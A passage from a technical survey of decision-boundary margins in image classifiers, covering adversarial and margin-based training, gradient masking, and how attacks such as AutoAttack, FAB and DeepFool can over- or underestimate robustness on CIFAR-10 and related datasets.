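where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The network must misclassify $x+\delta$, and every pixel value must stay in range. The first term shrinks as the network assigns less probability to the true class, the second shrinks with the perturbation, and a binary search sets the balance $\kappa$. After finding one perturbation, they searched for another at right angles to it, then for one at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50 per image.

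The table shows how many of the 100 images needed a perturbation longer than a given distance. The columns for the tenth direction count only perturbations at right angles to the previous nine.

| $\ell_2$ distance | Standard, nearest direction | Standard, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
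| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Paiton and colleagues report these results as accuracies, which match the counts multiplied by each network's accuracy on clean images. At a distance of 0.25, the standard network's accuracy is 1.9% and the adversarially trained network's is 79.9%. At 0.5, they are 0% and 65.4%. The architecture is very probably ResNet-50, because the WideResNet results appear separately.

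The standard network's margins are small and tightly bunched. Interpolating between the rows gives a median of about 0.11. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over all 3,072 color values, changes each by about half a step on the 255-step brightness scale.

The adversarially trained network has a median margin of about 0.84, and its margins vary much more. Training was supposed to protect every image out to a distance of 0.5, but for 28 images, a substantial minority, the boundary is within that distance, and for 12 of these it is within 0.25. For 40 other images, it is more than 1 away.

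With 100 images, a share of 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the difference between the networks. Selecting images that several networks classify correctly probably favors easier ones, so the typical margin over the whole test set may be smaller.

Architecture made little difference to the distances in the standard networks. Among the adversarially trained ones, the WideResNet had larger distances than the ResNet-50, but both differed far more from their standard counterparts than from each other. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method matters much more than the architecture, although they compared only two architectures on CIFAR-10, both residual networks.

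In the same measurements on 500 MNIST images, the standard network's accuracy fell to 1.8% at a distance of 2, eight times the distance that had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. An $\ell_2$ margin that is large for one dataset can therefore be small for another.

### Many nearby directions

The results for the tenth direction suggest that the boundary is not linear. For a linear classifier with two classes, any perturbation at right angles to the shortest one runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten classes there are nine rival boundaries, so if we ignore the limits on pixel values, a linear classifier has at most nine directions in which successive shortest perturbations, each at right angles to the earlier ones, reach a boundary. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. In the standard network, the tenth was shorter than 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images.

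To examine the space between these directions, they drew 100 random combinations of them and located the boundary along each by bisection. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions. Adversarial examples therefore seem to occupy large connected regions near an image, not isolated points or thin spikes.

However, they recorded a distance only if the perturbed image stayed within the valid pixel range. This left as few as 40% of the random directions for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary may be much farther away in the excluded directions, so the averages probably underestimate the distance to it.

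### Which directions have small margins

Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so the boundary can be close in all of them and far away in most others. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested whether the directions in which the boundary is close are those that help distinguish the classes.

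They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only random noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 points and reached 100% test accuracy. They then measured $\ell_2$ distances for 1,000 points, using a version of DeepFool restricted to a chosen set of directions.

| Directions the attack may use | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
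|---|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All directions at right angles to it | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
| A random three-dimensional subspace | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |
| A random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to the informative direction | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |

The median margin along the informative direction is half the distance between the classes, the most both classes can have at once. (The printed formula for the data puts the classes 10 apart, but the measured margins fit a separation of 5.) The margins in the noise directions are about five times as large but still finite. They would also be finite for a linear classifier, because chance patterns in a finite training set give the noise a small influence on the weights.

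Distances to the boundary within a random subspace show why networks with tiny margins can still tolerate random noise. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it within a subspace is the margin divided by the length of the boundary's unit normal projected onto that subspace. For a random subspace with $S$ of $D$ dimensions, this length is typically around $\sqrt{S/D}$. A single random direction in CIFAR-10 has $S = 1$ and $D = 3072$, so a margin of 0.11 corresponds to a distance of about 6. Random noise would have to be more than 50 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the prediction.

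In real images the informative directions aren't known in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth shading at low frequencies to fine texture at high ones. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small for low-frequency perturbations and large for high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, margins were much more even across frequencies.

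Two further experiments support the idea that these differences come from the data:

- Exchanging the low and high frequencies in every image before training largely reversed the pattern on MNIST and ImageNet. If the architecture alone had caused the pattern, it would have stayed the same.
- Removing the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images made the margins grow in those frequencies. A few more epochs on the filtered images had a similar effect on a network that had already learned from the originals.

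These results suggest that a network's decision boundary is close to an image mainly along the features the network uses to classify. If so, enlarging the margin requires the network to use features that differ more between classes, or to rely less on features that a small perturbation can change.

Adversarial training also moves the boundary in directions that do not determine the margin. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it increased the distance to the boundary most at high frequencies, where it was already far beyond the reach of the training perturbations. This resembles the excess distance that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli blamed for lower clean accuracy.

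### Boundary curvature and neighboring classes

Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary bends. A sphere of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$ in every direction, and a flat surface has curvature zero. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, so its curvature is not a useful measure. They therefore used networks with a smooth activation function and measured curvature at boundary points around 50 test images.

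Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. It flattened the boundary most within the subspaces that the attack had found and less in random ones. In standard networks, the boundary near images tended to have negative average curvature, which in the study's convention means it bends away from the image. The WideResNets showed a similar pattern, but those measurements covered only ten images.

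A flatter boundary doesn't necessarily make the linearized distance accurate, because that estimate depends on how the logit margin changes on the way to the boundary. For example, if the score is the earlier function $e^{-x} - e^{-3}$ of a single coordinate $x$, the boundary is perfectly flat, but the linearized distance from $x = 0$ is far too short.

Paiton and colleagues argue that formulas in earlier studies gave the wrong curvature, and they tested those formulas on spheres. One formula, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, had an average error of 0.1 for a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. Nine correct values of 1 and one extra zero would give exactly that error, so results based on the formula may be sound once the zero is removed. Another formula had a much more serious error, averaging about 150 on the same sphere.

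Adversarial training also changed which classes lay on the other side of the boundary. For each image, Paiton and colleagues recorded the wrong class the network predicted in each of the 50 directions and computed the entropy of these classes, which is higher when they are more varied. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten true classes, including cats, where it rose from 1.56 to 1.97. In the WideResNet, it rose for only six classes, and for cats it fell from 1.53 to 1.41. This is weak evidence that adversarial training generally increases variety, because there were only ten images per class and the results differed between architectures.

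### Margins that stay near zero

The average margin can rise while a large group of images remains easy to attack. Ding and colleagues looked for such a group by tracking 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images. After every epoch, they estimated each image's $\ell_2$ margin with 1,000 steps of the Decoupled Direction and Norm attack, which searches for a minimum-norm perturbation. They compared MMA training with a threshold of 3 to adversarial training with a fixed budget of 2.5.

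Nearly all the margins started close to zero, and both methods increased the average. But fixed-budget training left many margins near zero throughout, while raising others above 2.5. At the end, 37.8% of its margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for MMA training. Ding and colleagues conclude that fixed-budget training neglects difficult images and keeps increasing the margins of easy ones.

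This fits their theorem that a budget larger than an image's margin may not increase that margin. However, both shares presumably include training images that the networks misclassified, which have zero margin. These misclassified images may account for much of the difference, because a very large fixed budget tends to reduce clean accuracy.

The choice of budget also favors MMA training. A budget of 2.5 is five times the one used for Paiton and colleagues' networks, and in Ding and colleagues' tests, training with a budget of 1 nearly matched MMA training in clean accuracy and average perturbation length. The histograms are good evidence that a fixed budget can leave more than a third of the images near the boundary when it is too large, but not that every fixed budget does.

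### How the boundary moves during training

Ordinary training can also reduce margins as it improves accuracy. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. During training, they used DeepFool to measure $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances to the decision boundary. In their main example, a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, they measured these distances for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

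Distances were very small before training and jumped during the first epoch. They then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later, even when training and test errors were low. Adversarial training greatly reduced this decline and kept the average distance relatively high.

DeepFool can overestimate margins, but this probably doesn't explain the decline. Mickisch and colleagues describe their attack as linearizing the class probabilities. These probabilities flatten around an image as the network becomes more confident, so DeepFool's steps should tend to overshoot the boundary more later in training. That would make the distances appear to grow, but the measured distances shrank.

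The cause of the decline is less clear. Mickisch and colleagues doubt that it is overfitting, because the distances fell while test error was still improving. They also doubt that the networks were too small to combine accuracy with large margins, since the same architectures kept larger margins under adversarial training. But adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, so this comparison doesn't rule out a trade-off between accuracy and margin size. The distances may also fall because a network becomes more accurate by using more features, some of which an attacker can easily change. This would agree with the findings of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, but Mickisch and colleagues did not test it in their experiment.

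Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images were closer to the decision boundary on average than correctly classified ones, and moved even closer during training. This held for both standard and adversarial training. For misclassified images, they measured the distance at which the wrong prediction would change, instead of assigning a margin of zero. Some of these images may be close to being classified correctly, so a shorter distance is not necessarily a loss of robustness.

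Adversarial training increases margins on average, but a single update can reduce many of them. Xu and colleagues measured this with their formula for the speed of the boundary relative to an image. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and $\ell_\infty$ distances, and searched for the nearest boundary point with 100 steps of FAB. They replaced batch normalization, because it gives a network different boundaries in training and in use. They began with two partly trained networks:

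- one from ordinary training, with 85% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy;
- one from adversarial training, with 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy under PGD.

The researchers computed one adversarial training update for each network on a batch of images. The decision boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update was computed on those images. This may happen because enlarging one image's margin can shrink another's, and because the perturbation budget used in training exceeds these margins.

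Xu and colleagues then computed a DyART update for the same networks and images. In the conventionally trained network, this update moved the decision boundary toward 15.3% of the images with margins below 4/255, compared with 29.2% for the adversarial training update. In the adversarially trained network, DyART also moved the boundary toward a smaller share of images in the three groups with the smallest margins.

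The same difference appeared in full training runs. Under both methods, the boundary kept moving toward some vulnerable images, but the share of vulnerable images affected declined over time and was consistently lower with DyART.

These shares count only the direction of movement, so an image whose margin shrinks slightly counts the same as one that loses most of its margin. Xu and colleagues also rescaled the speeds in their plots, so the plots don't show the actual losses, and the speeds describe an infinitely small update. DyART seems to reduce conflicts between images, but these measurements don't show how much margin this saves.

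### Training and test images

Mickisch and colleagues found no significant difference between the average distances of training and test images to the decision boundary. Ordinary training therefore doesn't seem to push the boundary farther from training images than from test images. With samples of 1,000 images, they could have missed a small difference, and the distributions could differ even if the averages are equal.

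Adversarial training can produce a clear difference between margins on training and test images. In Xu and colleagues' full training runs, both adversarial training and DyART eventually had higher robust accuracy on training images than on test images, which means that a larger share of the training images had margins large enough to survive the attack. Meanwhile, the share of training images that the boundary moved toward was falling. A decrease in that share therefore doesn't guarantee larger margins on new images.

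### Margins as predictors of accuracy on new images

The generalization gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on training images and its accuracy on test images. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) tried to predict this gap using only training images. They trained 756 networks that differed in width, learning rate, regularization and other settings, and trained some of them on images with incorrect labels.

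For each network they computed linearized $\ell_2$ distances at the input and three hidden layers, using only correctly classified training images. As hidden-layer distances depend on the scale of the layer's outputs, they divided each distance by

$$\sqrt{\nu_l} = \sqrt{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(h_{l,i})},$$

where $h_{l,i}$ is output $i$ of layer $l$ and the variance is over training images. Rescaling a layer's outputs leaves this ratio unchanged.

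They summarized the distances at each layer with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and an upper and a lower limit that exclude extreme values. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers. The table gives its adjusted $R^2$, the share of variation in the gap that the regression explains, corrected for the number of predictors.

| Predictors | Convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | Residual networks, CIFAR-10 | Residual networks, CIFAR-100 |
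|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, scaled distances | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Four layers, unscaled distances | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Best single layer, scaled distances | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Input margin estimated from the Jacobian | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The regression also worked on networks that Jiang and colleagues had left out when fitting it, with $R^2$ values of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. Sokolić and colleagues' Jacobian-based estimate had a negative $R^2$ on such networks, so it predicted their gaps less accurately than guessing the average would have.

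These results support using margins across several layers to predict generalization, but they give much less support for using the input-space margin. Jiang and colleagues compared a network with 55.2% test accuracy with one that reached 85.1%. The more accurate network had larger distances at the hidden layers but slightly smaller ones at the input. Similarly, Mickisch and colleagues found that average input distances fell as test accuracy rose.

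A high $R^2$ also doesn't mean that increasing these distances would improve accuracy. The regression can give some distances positive weights and others negative ones. The networks also differed in their settings, and a setting such as regularization could affect both the distances and the generalization gap without either causing the other. Training experiments test this more directly. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the networks whose DeepFool perturbations grew most did not reliably gain the most accuracy.

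### Ranking images by their logit margins

Measuring an input-space margin can take hundreds of gradient computations, while a logit margin takes one forward pass. If the two margins rank images in the same order, a property called margin consistency, the logit margin could identify fragile images without an attack.

Whether the orders agree depends on how steeply the logit margin falls toward the boundary. Let $g(x)$ be the logit margin of a correctly classified image, $d(x)$ its input-space margin, and $s(x)$ the average rate at which the logit margin falls along the shortest path to the boundary. The logit margin is zero at the end of that path, so

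$$d(x) = \frac{g(x)}{s(x)}.$$

Suppose one image has a logit margin of 4 and an average slope of 20, and another has a logit margin of 2 and an average slope of 4. Their input-space margins are 0.2 and 0.5, so the image with the larger logit margin is easier to attack. If the slopes of all images were within a factor of 1.5 of one another, the logit margin would correctly order any two images whose logit margins differed by more than that factor. Multiplying all the logits by the same number scales every slope equally, so it preserves the order of images within a network but makes logit margins unreliable for comparing networks.

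Adversarial training may make the slopes more similar across images, because it penalizes steep falls in the logit margin within the perturbation budget. Paiton and colleagues measured flatter boundaries, but that doesn't show that adversarial training has this effect, since two images can lie near equally flat parts of the boundary and still have very different slopes. Xu and colleagues warn against using the logit margin to decide which images need more protection.

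The training loss could also weaken the relationship between logit margin and distance to the boundary. For example, MMA training without its extra clean loss doesn't directly reward a high logit margin at a correctly classified clean image, so two images could have similar logit margins but very different distances. High robust accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee margin consistency, which has to be checked for each network by comparing logit margins with measured distances.

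## Why attacks can overstate a margin

An attack gives only an upper bound on a margin, because it can miss adversarial examples. Weak attacks therefore make margins look too large. Running a second attack and keeping the shorter perturbation for each image can only improve the estimate. Suppose one attack finds perturbations of length 0.3 and 0.9 for two images, and another finds 0.6 and 0.4. The attacks average 0.6 and 0.5 separately, but combining them this way gives an average of 0.35.

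Gradient masking is the most common cause of large overestimates. It occurs when gradients no longer lead attacks to adversarial examples that still exist nearby. Margin training carries a particular risk of this because shrinking the input gradient increases the linearized distance but can also leave the gradient too small to guide an attack.

### A flat score with the boundary close by

Suppose an input has a single coordinate, with its clean value at $x = 0$, and the logit margin is

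$$g(x) = \min\{1,\; 7 - 10|x|\}.$$

The logit margin stays at 1 until $|x| = 0.6$ and then drops to zero at $|x| = 0.7$, so the input-space margin at $x = 0$ is 0.7. Because the slope at $x = 0$ is zero, the linearized distance is infinite and PGD started there never moves, regardless of its budget or number of steps. Yet with a budget of 0.8, trying the two endpoints would reveal an adversarial example.

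A random start helps in this case. With a budget of 0.8, a quarter of starting points lie outside the flat region, so ten restarts find the boundary 94% of the time. If the input instead has 100 coordinates and their average replaces $x$ in the formula, the $\ell_\infty$ margin is still 0.7, since raising every coordinate by 0.7 reaches the boundary. But the coordinates of a random start mostly cancel, so their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.05. Leaving the flat region would take a deviation 13 times as large, so no practical number of restarts would be enough.

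In real networks, the surface is rarely this flat. More often, it has a slight slope that leads the attack in an unhelpful direction. Ding and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem in MMA training and added a loss on clean images to make the surface steeper.

### Logit scale, rival classes and step size

The input gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero even when the gradients of the logits do not. It is proportional to the total probability of the wrong classes. With two classes and a logit margin of 2, that probability is 12%. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces it to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and multiplying them by 100 reduces it to about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD in $\ell_\infty$ uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it still works when the gradient is small, but a gradient of exactly zero stops it.

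In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked a published CIFAR-10 defense with a budget of 8/255. The network appeared to have 90.2% robust accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy. Dividing its logits by a million, which changes none of its predictions, lowered this to 12.9%. A larger step size lowered it to 2.5%, and their own attack, FAB, gave 0.3%.

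This matters for the linearized loss of Elsayed and colleagues, because freezing its denominator encourages larger logits during training. One network that Brooks and colleagues trained with a variant of this loss kept 49.3% accuracy under an attack that used the cross-entropy loss but only 0.1% under AutoAttack, and large logits may help explain the difference.

Attacking the logit margin avoids the vanishing probabilities, but it can lead toward a class whose boundary is not the nearest. Suppose that under a perturbation $(a, b)$, the true class's logit exceeds class B's by $2 - 4a$ and class C's by $3 - 10b$. Class B starts with a higher logit than class C, so the attack changes only $a$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.4, it reduces the gap with class B from 2 to 0.4 and fails, although changing $b$ by 0.3 would have reached the boundary with class C. A targeted attack, which aims at one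 chosen class, finds this perturbation when it aims at C.

The step size can also make an attack fail. Suppose the network misclassifies only inputs between 0.72 and 0.78, and the gradient always points toward the middle of that interval. An attack that starts at 0 and takes steps of 0.1 reaches 0.7, jumps to 0.8, and then alternates between the two. With steps of 0.05, it would reach 0.75 and succeed. In tests by Croce and Hein, PGD's loss usually stopped improving after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which didn't give better results in the end. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

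### How AutoAttack addresses these failures

Two of AutoAttack's four parts use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with steps twice as long as the budget. At set points, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. It then continues from the best point so far. The long early steps explore the allowed region, and the shorter ones search its most promising part.

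The first part runs APGD on cross-entropy. The second uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. In its untargeted form, this difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)},$$

where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For a true class with logit 5 and rivals with 3 and 2, the loss is $-2/3$, and multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a targeted version and aims at each of the nine highest-scoring rivals in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.

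On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of the attack gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons. The difference exceeded 11 percentage points for three CIFAR-10 defenses and was 8.5 points for an MMA network.

The third part is a targeted version of FAB, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class instead of maximizing the loss. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's output scores. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that move the scores closer to a misclassification. It would also make no progress if the scores were perfectly flat, but it can succeed where the scores vary and the gradients are zero or misleading.

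AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested it on 49 deterministic models from published defenses. The last column of the table below shows the largest gap, on any one model, between each attack and the best single attack.

| Part | Problem it addresses | Largest shortfall (percentage points) |
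|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Badly chosen step size | 89 |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | Logit scale, wrong rival class | 12 |
| Targeted FAB | Logit scale, step size | 59 |
| Square Attack | Uninformative gradients | 70 |

Three of the four parts can fail almost completely when used alone. All four together gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

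AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) describes a CIFAR-10 defense, k-winners-take-all, for which AutoAttack found 18.5% robust accuracy. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered this to 7.4%. The defense keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its scores jump as the input changes, and a gradient approximates them only very close to the input where it was computed.

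### Attacks that look for the shortest perturbation

Fixed-budget attacks keep a perturbation within the budget but don't try to make it any shorter. Minimum-norm attacks estimate the margin more directly. Like DeepFool, FAB linearizes the boundary at each step, but it also pulls each new point toward the original input, and after crossing the boundary it moves a tenth of the way back to the input and continues. Finally, it searches briefly for a closer crossing on the line back to the input and returns the shortest successful perturbation.

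For the score $2 - x^2$ from the earlier example, the true margin at $x = 0.1$ is 1.3142, but DeepFool stopped at a distance of 9.95. FAB, without the small overshoot that it normally adds, finds distances of 9.95, 4.54, 2.23, 1.43 and 1.3145 in its first five steps.

FAB also does better on real networks. Croce and Hein compared attacks on six networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at five $\ell_2$ budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under the Carlini and Wagner attack and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. This is a reason to be cautious about margins measured with DeepFool, as many early ones were. Even a comparison between two networks can mislead if DeepFool overestimates one network's margin much more than the other's.

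The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN) works only in $\ell_2$. It takes just the direction from the gradient and sets the perturbation's length separately, shortening it after a success and lengthening it after a failure. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues extends this approach to other norms. Neither attack's step length depends on the size of the gradient.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, giving each up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They turned fixed-budget attacks such as APGD into minimum-norm attacks by searching for the smallest budget at which each one succeeded. For every image they took the shortest perturbation that any attack had found as the best known distance. They then scored each attack by its optimality,

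$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A^*},$$

where $\rho(0)$ is clean accuracy, $\epsilon_0$ is the largest of the best known distances, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the curves of robust accuracy up to $\epsilon_0$ for this attack and for the best known distances. These areas are mean margins, capped at $\epsilon_0$. If the best known distances for three images are 1, 2 and 3, and an attack finds 1, 2.5 and 3, its optimality is $(3 - 2.17)/(3 - 2)$, or 83%.

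The table gives optimality in percent for $\ell_2$ attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, using one implementation of each attack.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified training | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | k-winners-take-all | Adversarial training with extra data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
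| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

FAB is about as good as DDN and FMN on four of the networks but nearly useless on k-winners-take-all, probably because FAB, like DeepFool, uses a local gradient to calculate where the boundary should be. That calculation fails when the network's scores jump. DDN, FMN and APGD only follow the gradient's direction. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the two versions of APGD did best on CIFAR-10, both with an average optimality above 97%.

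These scores measure how close an attack comes to the shortest known distance, which may still be longer than the true margin. AttackBench includes no gradient-free attacks, so the shortest known distances for k-winners-take-all could be far too long. Cinà and colleagues also found large differences between implementations of the same attack. For $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet, one version of APGD scored 97.0% and the original code scored 39.1%. The two used different losses by default, so a study that names only the attack omits details that can decide the result.

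### When training depends on the attack

MMA training and DyART both run an attack during training, so a weak search gives wrong distances during training as well as in later measurements. For the flat score with 100 coordinates, MMA's search starts with PGD, which stays at its random starting point. The search then moves outward from the example through that point until it crosses the boundary. A typical random direction crosses the boundary at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of about 12, although the margin is 0.7. With a threshold $d_{\max}$ of 2, the search would stop before reaching the boundary, and training would treat the example as already robust and leave it out of the margin term.

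Ordinary adversarial training uses a fixed attack budget, and an example whose attack fails still contributes a loss at the point where the attack stopped. In MMA training, if the attack fails, only the extra loss on clean images would remain, and that loss doesn't directly move the boundary away from the example.

If an attack overstates margins during training, evaluating the network with the same attack can overstate them again. Ding and colleagues partly avoided this by tracking margins with a different attack, DDN, but DDN also follows gradients, so a flat loss surface could cause both attacks to miss nearby adversarial examples. DyART trains with a version of FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, so the other three test its networks more independently.

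### Adaptive attacks and basic checks

Evaluators design an adaptive attack for the particular defense they are testing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued for such attacks in 2018, when they showed that several recent defenses had mainly obscured their gradients. Croce and colleagues describe two techniques used in adaptive attacks. If part of a network has no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of that part when computing gradients. If the network behaves randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

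An adaptive attack can still be weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, including several whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. The evaluator has to work out why existing attacks fail and change the attack accordingly. For a margin-trained network with a flat loss, this could mean starting from perturbations that succeed on another network, or attacking the logit gap to each other class separately. For DyART, it could mean replacing the FAB search with one that doesn't use local gradients to estimate where the boundary is.

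Before trusting a claim about margins, a reader can look for four simpler checks:

- **Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows.** If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray. A deterministic classifier gives that gray image only one label, so with ten equally common classes, at most 10% of images can survive. If more survive, the attack is failing.
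- **Gradient-free attacks should do no better than gradient-based ones.** They use less information about the network, so if they do better, the gradients are probably misleading. K-winners-take-all fails this check.
- **Transferred perturbations should do no better than direct attacks.** An attack on another network follows that network's gradients, and should be less effective than one that follows the right ones.
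- **Additional steps and restarts should make little difference.** If accuracy is still falling, the search hasn't finished.

It is best to compare attacks image by image, because two attacks can leave the same overall accuracy while succeeding on different images. A network can also pass one check and fail another. The MMA network, for example, passed the gradient-free check but failed the transfer check. Passing all four checks makes masking less likely, but it doesn't prove that the measured distances are close to the true margins.

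### Automating the evaluation

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to automate some of the judgment that adaptive testing requires. In *AutoAdvExBench*, they gave language-model agents the papers and code for published defenses and asked them to produce adversarial images. The benchmark has 51 implementations from research code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as clear exercises. The best agent on the research implementations broke 21% of them. Another broke only 13% of them but 75% of the exercises, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working with untidy code. These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do.

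Finding attacks suits automation because anyone can verify a successful attack by running the network on the altered images. But an agent's failure to find an attack is not evidence that the network is robust.

Other tools look for signs of masking before running compute-heavy attacks. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines more than 50 attacks with a screening step that checks, among other things, whether an attack has reached a point where small moves within the budget no longer raise the loss. On its own, this check would miss the flat score described earlier, where the gradient is zero from the start. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by the screening had masked gradients. That figure measures false alarms but doesn't count the masked networks that the screening missed.

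## Results of strong attacks on margin-trained networks

At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for nearly every image in networks trained to maximize the linearized distance to the decision boundary. Networks trained using points on the decision boundary, as in MMA training and DyART, are much more robust. The best of them are about as robust as networks from well-tuned adversarial training with a fixed perturbation limit.

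### Linearized losses

Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16, a convolutional network without residual connections, on CIFAR-10. They started with a loss on the linearized $\ell_\infty$ distance and tried parts of DyART with it: a burn-in period of ordinary training, the exponential cost, distances from the FAB search, and the soft boundary. They also trained networks with DyART itself. For each kind of training, they selected the network that did best on validation images under APGD with cross-entropy. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the margin term.

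| Training | Clean | APGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Linearized loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| Linearized loss, burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| Linearized loss, burn-in, exponential cost, $\lambda = 25$ | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| Linearized loss, burn-in, exponential cost, $\lambda = 1000$ | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| FAB distances | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
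| FAB distances, soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of test images on which APGD on cross-entropy failed but one of AutoAttack's other three attacks succeeded. For the linearized loss with $\lambda = 1000$, that share was 49%. Adversarial examples existed within the budget for nearly all images, but following the cross-entropy gradient found them for fewer than half of the correctly classified ones. This strongly suggests gradient masking. In an ordinary adversarially trained network, the two figures nearly agree. Croce and Hein measured 44.75% and 44.04% for the one that Mądry and colleagues published.

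The jump from 26.78% to 49.26% came from raising $\lambda$ from 25 to 1,000, not from the exponential shape of the cost. This fits the explanation that large logits cause the masking, because a margin term with forty times the weight rewards larger logits more strongly. Brooks and colleagues do not report logit sizes or separate results for the other three attacks, so the explanation remains a guess. Rerunning APGD with the logits divided by a constant would test it.

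Selecting networks by their performance against a cross-entropy attack may have made the problem worse. It favors networks with large margins, but also networks whose gradients keep the attack from finding adversarial examples that exist.

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and a heavier penalty on small margins improve robustness, but their evidence comes almost entirely from APGD on cross-entropy. Burn-in nearly doubled accuracy under that attack, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0% with a budget of 8/255. The margins may still have grown, since this result shows only that they were all below 8/255. An increase from 1/255 to 3/255 would not change the AutoAttack accuracy at that budget, and Brooks and colleagues did not test smaller ones.

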